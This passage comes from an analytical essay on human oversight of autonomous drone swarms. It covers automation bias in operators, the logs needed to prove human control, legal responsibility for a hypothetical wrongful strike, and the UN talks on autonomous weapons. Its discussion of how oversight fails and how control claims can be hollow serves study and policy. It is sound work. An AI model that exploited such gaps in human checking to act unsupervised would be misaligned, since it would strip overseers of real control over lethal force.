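Research on drone supervisors has found the opposite problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people recordings of simulated searches by four drones. The drones sometimes changed their behaviour on their own and displayed a reason, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. Some of the reasons were wrong. In one recording, a drone misidentified an object as a person and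 began to track it.

Seventy-eight online workers with no drone expertise each watched one of five recordings, which lasted about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. The researchers then asked them what had happened.

Everyone noticed when one drone correctly reacted to mist, but two drones acting at once were harder to follow. In that case, 64% of the online workers understood both actions if the explanations were short, but only 48% did if they were detailed. The extra detail seems to have made the swarm harder to understand, although the two groups watched different recordings.

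Wrong reports misled both groups. The online workers correctly perceived 62.5% of the situation when the single drone was right about the mist, but only 23% when it was wrong about the person. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed a person was there. Most of the online workers had looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to, so opening the video is weak evidence that an operator checked the advice successfully. Several complained that objects in the video were hard to make out.

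Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. They may be right, but their display always gave an explanation, so they had no comparison group. The participants also had nothing to approve or stop, so the study is better evidence about their awareness than about their decisions.

It is unclear how far the results apply to trained operators. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies of AI advice and none in four others. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. None of these studies involved swarms, but they are a reason to expect trained operators to catch more errors than online workers. The seven experienced participants are a reason to be cautious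 about that expectation, though they were few and also had nothing at stake.

### Workload and time pressure

The online workers in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study also rated their workload. The median ratings were 66 and 72.5 for the two recordings with a single event, and 86 and 84.5 for those with two events, one of which was misreported. The median was 74 for two simultaneous events that didn't require switching between the map and the video. Workers most often complained that things happened too fast. Only about 20% of those who saw the two harder recordings said they had watched the video from both drones.

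An operator facing several requests at once can easily approve one without looking because another needs attention. The study didn't vary the time available, so it doesn't show how many more wrong approvals each lost second would cause. But if checking a target properly takes 20 seconds and the swarm sends six requests a minute, the operator can properly check at most half of them. The same limits on attention determine fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, but an operator who approves requests without checking them can appear to manage any number.

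Participants in a simulated triage task described in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AI help, and they rated their trust in it highly. Neither result shows that they would have noticed bad advice, because someone who has stopped checking the advice may also find the work easy and trust the system.

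In newer designs, software also selects more of what the operator sees. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator can type that one of several houses might be on fire. A program on the ground station plans the mission, and a separate AI agent for each drone checks possible incidents. The operator then receives the locations and camera images of the incidents the system has detected. This greatly reduces how much the operator has to watch, but an operator who sees only those images has little independent information for challenging the software's findings and may never learn about a fire it missed.

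*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) reports a simulator study of searches for missing people in which software rated the drones' alerts for the operator. Such a rating can influence a decision before the operator has looked at any of the alerts.

### What a developer would have to record

To estimate the human share, a developer needs more than a list of approvals:

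| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The software's advice on every object, including those it dismissed, with its version number | Comparing the operator's decisions with the advice |
| The images, labels, ratings and alternatives on the screen | Establishing what the operator could have known and chosen |
| When the request appeared, when the operator opened the video and when the answer came | Finding approvals that were too fast for a proper check |
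| Approvals, refusals, changes of target and requests that expired without an answer | Counting overrides and separating consent from silence |
| What the object turned out to be, if anyone found out | Judging whether the overrides improved the decisions |

Leaving out the objects the software dismissed would badly distort the result. Suppose the log contains only recommended strikes and the operator approved 95% of them. The advice is the same in every entry, so knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the operator's answer. The top and bottom of the formula are then equal and the human share comes out as 1, so a developer could honestly report complete human control even though the operator almost always said yes.

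The time between a request and its approval is more useful for ruling out a proper check than for proving one. Nobody can study a video in half a second, but a thirty-second delay may mean that the operator thought carefully or was busy with another drone.

The developer also needs many decisions made under similar conditions. If an operator follows the advice in all 100 of 100 cases, the true rate of departures could still be about 3%. In the simplified example, the operator's share would then be 0.19 instead of 0. Combining flights helps only if the operator and the software behave much the same way throughout. Douer and Meyer warn that learning and fatigue break this assumption, and a software update could too.

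Even a complete log can't show whether an operator checked good advice and agreed with it or approved it unread. To find out, the developer could put deliberate errors into training flights. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator needs to know during a simulated search, such as the robots' positions, their distance from the target and the time left. A trainer could pause the simulation and ask the operator about these, then include ten false targets among a hundred requests for approval. An operator who rejects eight of the ten is clearly checking, but one who approves all ten would probably approve any target the swarm proposed.

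## Who answers for a swarm when control cannot be shown

Suppose the twelve drones over the farmland are armed and belong to an army at war. Drone 7 attacks the lorry and kills the farmer driving it. Because the drone destroys itself and the ground station's log is incomplete, nobody can establish whether the target came from the operator, an earlier order or the software. The farmer's family will still want to know who is responsible.

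Who answers for a swarm depends on the kind of responsibility involved. A state can owe compensation, a commander can be responsible for subordinates' crimes, a person can be guilty of their own crime, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. Each requires different facts, only some of which concern who or what controlled the drones.

### Four kinds of responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, this responsibility covers all acts by members of those forces, even when they disobey orders. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that soldiers launched, even if its software chose the target.

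The cause can still matter to the state in two ways. If an intruder had taken over drone 7 on behalf of another country, that country would be responsible for the attack. And killing a civilian isn't always unlawful, because an army may take every feasible precaution and still make an honest mistake. To judge whether this happened, a court would have to look at what people knew and did before the attack.

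Command responsibility makes military commanders responsible for crimes by their forces. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it applies if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. If the operator deliberately attacked a farmer, the commander may be responsible too. But software can't commit a crime, so if it chose the lorry by mistake, there was no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent. Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to launch the swarm. That decision is harder to defend if the software had already made such a mistake, because the commander then knew what it could do.

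Who was in control matters most for individual criminal guilt, which depends on what a person knew and intended. At the International Criminal Court, the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent to attack them. An operator who recognised the driver as a farmer and ordered the attack would be guilty. An operator who honestly took the lorry for an army vehicle probably wouldn't be, and neither would one who had asked only for a search. Some war-crimes courts have also accepted recklessness, which is knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway.

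A manufacturer's liability depends on whether a defect caused the harm. Autonomy matters only indirectly, because a defect can do more harm when the software decides more. In the United States, the family would find it hard to sue the maker of a military drone. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), contractors have a defence against design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about.

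In the European Union, missing evidence about a civilian swarm can count against its manufacturer. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that never recorded the flight has nothing to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

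The table applies the four kinds of responsibility to the farmer's death.

| Who may be responsible | Live command | Standing instruction | Software decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Responsible for the attack | Responsible for the attack | Responsible for the attack |
| The commander, for subordinates | Yes, if the operator committed a crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | Yes, if the instruction was itself a crime and the commander should have prevented or punished it | No, because no subordinate committed a crime |
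| An individual, for a crime | The operator, if they knew the driver was a civilian | Whoever gave the instruction, if they meant it to cover civilians | Probably nobody, unless someone launched the swarm knowing that it would attack civilians |
| The manufacturer | Only if a defect misled the operator or misdirected the drone | If a defect made the software misapply the instruction | If a defect led to the choice |

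The standard of proof also differs. Civil courts commonly require a claim to be more likely than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An 80% probability that the operator chose the lorry might be enough for a compensation claim but wouldn't be enough for a conviction. If the evidence fits all three causes equally well, the state is still responsible, but a prosecution of the operator will probably fail.

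### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and they have less control over it the more it learns and chooses for itself. The commanding officer accepted a risk but didn't make the weapon's choice and couldn't have predicted it. Sparrow also ruled out the machine, since it makes no sense to punish something that can't suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control every shot but are too young to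 bear full responsibility.

A state's duty to pay compensation doesn't answer Sparrow, because he was writing about the blame that individuals deserve. A better objection is that armies already use weapons whose exact effects nobody can predict. An artillery officer can't say exactly where each shell will land but is still responsible for firing into a village. Sparrow's defenders can reply that gunners know how widely shells scatter, whereas perhaps nobody knows how often drone 7's software will mistake a farmer's lorry for a military one. If so, the size of the responsibility gap depends on how well people understand the software before they use it.

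Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, took a more practical approach in a 2022 study. Burak Oktenli summarises it in his Lieber Institute article as four sources of difficulty:

1. The law is unsettled on how its rules apply to autonomous weapons.
2. Some software is unpredictable, which makes old disputes about fault worse.
3. So many people take part, from programmers to commanders, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.
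4. Commanders can't easily foresee what the weapon will do when they commit to using it.

Oktenli considers only the fourth partly an engineering problem. But engineering could also help with the third, because logs from each firm's part of the system can show at which stage the lorry became a target.

### Taking responsibility before launch

One reply to Sparrow is that people can take responsibility in advance, while they still have time to think. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modeled on the advance care directives in which patients set out the medical treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. A commander would similarly set out what a swarm may do and accept responsibility for it.

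According to Devitt, people are morally responsible for a decision only if they are free and able to make it and can foresee its consequences reasonably well. An operator who has two seconds to react may not meet these conditions. Before signing a directive, commanders would therefore work with the system in training, exercises and simulations. Simulations would slow down weapons that act too fast for people to follow and speed up those that do nothing for days. Planners would break a swarm's decisions into parts, run many simulated missions at high speed and show the commanders how the results varied.

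Simulations can make mistakes foreseeable overall, even if nobody can predict any particular one. Suppose tests show that the swarm picks the wrong object in 2% of attacks, and the commander authorises 50 attacks. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

The commander couldn't then claim that a mistaken attack was unforeseeable, even though nobody knew it would hit this farmer. This removes much of Sparrow's gap for moral blame, but much less of it for criminal guilt, because accepting a 2% error rate isn't the same as intending to attack civilians.

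A directive would also be useful as evidence. It exists before launch and stays on the ground, so it survives a crash or jamming. If the army lodged a hash of the directive with an outside body, it could later prove nobody had rewritten the document after the attack. Investigators could compare the attack with what the commander had authorised, but if the drone had gone beyond the directive, they couldn't learn why from the directive itself.

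The medical comparison is imperfect because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders accept risks to other people. Devitt acknowledges that a system may behave in ways that no such contract can fully explain, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns. She also doesn't specify what a directive must contain or how narrow it must be.

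### Three ways of combining decisions

How a swarm combines its drones' readings into one action also affects what a commander can foresee. Oktenli describes three patterns from the war in Ukraine.

In the first pattern, a small group attacks only when every drone has met its own threshold for recognising a target. Oktenli considers responsibility relatively easy to trace here, because a commander can point to a confirmation for each drone. His example is small Ukrainian teams early in the war, in which people gave and recorded the confirmations. But three programs could also each confirm that their threshold had been met, without any human decision.

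Agreement among all the drones may also offer less protection than it seems to. Suppose that each of three drones mistakes a farm lorry for an army lorry 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together in one case in 8,000 (0.05³). But drones that run the same software and see the lorry from the same side will tend to make the same mistake, so all three could be wrong together in close to one case in 20.

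In the second pattern, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and the planners expect to lose the rest. No single drone's behaviour shows whether the operation was lawful. The last clear human decisions may be whether to launch the swarm and how many drones must reach their targets.

In the third, one drone coordinates the attack and the rest follow it. According to Oktenli, RUSI analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. The human decision lies in the leader's settings, so in principle it is easy to find. But the followers repeat the leader's errors, and an enemy who deceives the leader misleads them all. A court would have to ask whether the person who chose the leader's settings understood what the followers would do.

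Engineers and commanders choose the pattern long before the flight. Oktenli argues that if the design never required a human decision at the moment of attack, a commander can't find one afterwards. Better logs would then only show that nobody had made one.

### The Pentagon's directive and Project Agincourt

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version, which Devitt quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a swarm with a human on the loop can count as autonomous.

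The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the United States avoided the word "control" because it could imply constant human input. A US delegation to the UN talks argued that an operator who approves recommended strikes by reflex may have control over the weapon but exercises little or no judgement. In the 2012 version that Firlej and Taeihagh studied, a weapon that can't carry out an attack as the operator intended must also request more input or break off the attack.

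Most of the evidence the directive requires dates from before the weapon is used. Developers have to test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons. The tests might show that drone 7's software usually stays within its limits, but not who chose the lorry. The 2023 version also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, including that systems should be "traceable". This principle covers auditable methods, data sources and documentation, so it mainly concerns how developers built the system. The directive therefore requires evidence that people can exercise judgement, but not a record that they did so in each attack. Rules of engagement might require more, but Firlej and Taeihagh note that these are classified.

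The institutions are changing faster than this policy. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a memo creating Project Agincourt, which is to establish a path by 1 October 2027 to a new command for autonomous warfare, AUTOWARCOM. The National Law Review describes the command as still a concept. The president could create it under existing law and would have to notify Congress within 60 days, but the budget powers Hegseth wants may require new legislation. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, but the final bill may drop that provision.

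According to the National Law Review, the office in charge of the project is already coordinating investment in autonomous systems, advising on staffing and developing a faster way to buy and test the systems. None of these tasks requires anyone to record who controlled an attack, but the office could make such records a condition of purchase. This would be a good time to do so, because the US Army's guidance of 1 October calls for faster delivery of several kinds of autonomous system, including artillery and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028.

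### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews.

Oktenli wants Article 36 reviews to cover how a swarm combines its members' decisions. Before the swarm flies, the reviewer should be able to say where human judgement comes in for each mode. With Swarmer's software, that would mean separate answers for missions with marked targets and missions with a kill box. But Article 36 doesn't require a record of which mode a drone later used, so investigators might be unable to explain an attack even by a swarm that passed its review.

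A review also covers only the version of the weapon it examined. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from the talks on autonomous weapons, one delegation supported new reviews after substantial changes to a weapon. Such a rule would be very hard to apply to drones that can receive a new autonomy package in the field.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, blinding lasers and some other arms. It has 128 parties. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains that they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

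In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding report that could become the basis for a treaty. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair interpreted the report's definition of an autonomous weapon as depending on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. A drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode, such as the Kargu-2, would therefore seem to count as autonomous in either mode. Investigators wouldn't need to know the mode to tell whether the rules applied, but they might still need to know it to tell whether someone had broken them.

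The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. A drone that can choose among all the lorries in an area would meet the definition, even though a person had ordered an attack on lorries, but one that can attack only the three lorries its operator marked would not.

The draft rules would have come closer than the final text to requiring evidence of human control. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation welcomes the inclusion of predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions any of the three. The organisation blames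 Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text.

An earlier draft also listed "assurances that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters", which Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep. A developer could hardly give that assurance without command authentication that distinguishes a person from a program. Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that the final text's references to control shouldn't mean constant direct control at every phase, and that software may act within limits a person authorised earlier. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Investigators might need that material to find out why drone 7's software selected the lorry.

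The next step was up to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

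When the conference ended before dawn on 21 November, the parties had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, but not to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

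### For and against a binding treaty

About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Supporters argue that these weapons are spreading faster than the law is developing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warn of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Some states argue that existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and people, while a machine may have selected the target.

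The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States and Russia reply that existing law is enough. They have a reasonable case. An army must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon it uses. They prefer national guidelines, which each government can adapt to its own forces. A treaty may also be hard to verify, since a permitted weapon and a banned one can differ by one software setting. If the largest arms producers stayed out, the treaty would mainly restrict the countries that supported it.

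Existing law settles the state's responsibility for the farmer's death. It is less effective against individuals, because a commander's duty to take precautions is hard to enforce if nobody can establish what the commander authorised. A treaty could help by requiring armies to keep records of human decisions and show them to inspectors. Making the September text binding wouldn't achieve this, since it no longer mentions traceability. Restoring the traceability requirement would probably help attribution more than making the text binding, although a record-keeping rule that states could ignore wouldn't help much either.

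Some observers and former officers want states to consider talks outside the convention, where one country couldn't block the rest. Such talks could produce stronger rules sooner, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced swarms.

### When a state blames the software

A government gains little in law by blaming software for an attack, because it is responsible either way, but the excuse may help it a great deal politically. A country that has just lost soldiers to a foreign drone may retaliate if it believes the attack was deliberate but accept an apology for a malfunction. A government that attacked on purpose therefore has a reason to claim a malfunction, so the other side may not believe the claim even when it is true.

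Governments have refused to believe each other's claims of technical error before. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The United States blamed faulty target information and outdated maps, but China rejected the explanation. A similar dispute arose in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Poland's government insisted that the incursion was deliberate.

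A swarm that selects its own targets could make such disputes harder to settle, because there may be no live order for anyone to intercept. Outsiders also have little other evidence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in an attack, and the brief UN account of the Kargu-2 in Libya could be read in two opposite ways.

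Bayes' rule shows why a denial by itself changes little. Suppose the country that suffered the attack initially sees a 20% chance that it was a malfunction. It expects a government to claim a malfunction 95% of the time if there was one and 80% of the time if the attack was deliberate. These figures are invented. After the claim, the probability of a malfunction is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 23%

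Suppose the government instead hands over logs that match hashes it deposited abroad before the attack, and the logs show a malfunction. If this would happen in 50% of real malfunctions but only 5% of deliberate attacks, the probability of a malfunction rises to 71%. The 50% figure isn't higher because even an innocent government has good reasons to withhold its logs. They could reveal how its drones recognise targets and how an enemy might deceive them. Under Gubrud and Altmann's scheme of sealed records, the government would have to disclose only the record of the disputed attack, which might make it more willing to cooperate.

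Sealed records help less if a third country wants to provoke a conflict and feeds the swarm false positions near a border. The government that launched the swarm could truthfully deny ordering an attack, and its logs would show the drones apparently staying on its own side. The neighboring government would have the wreckage on its territory and a strong reason to think the logs were forged.
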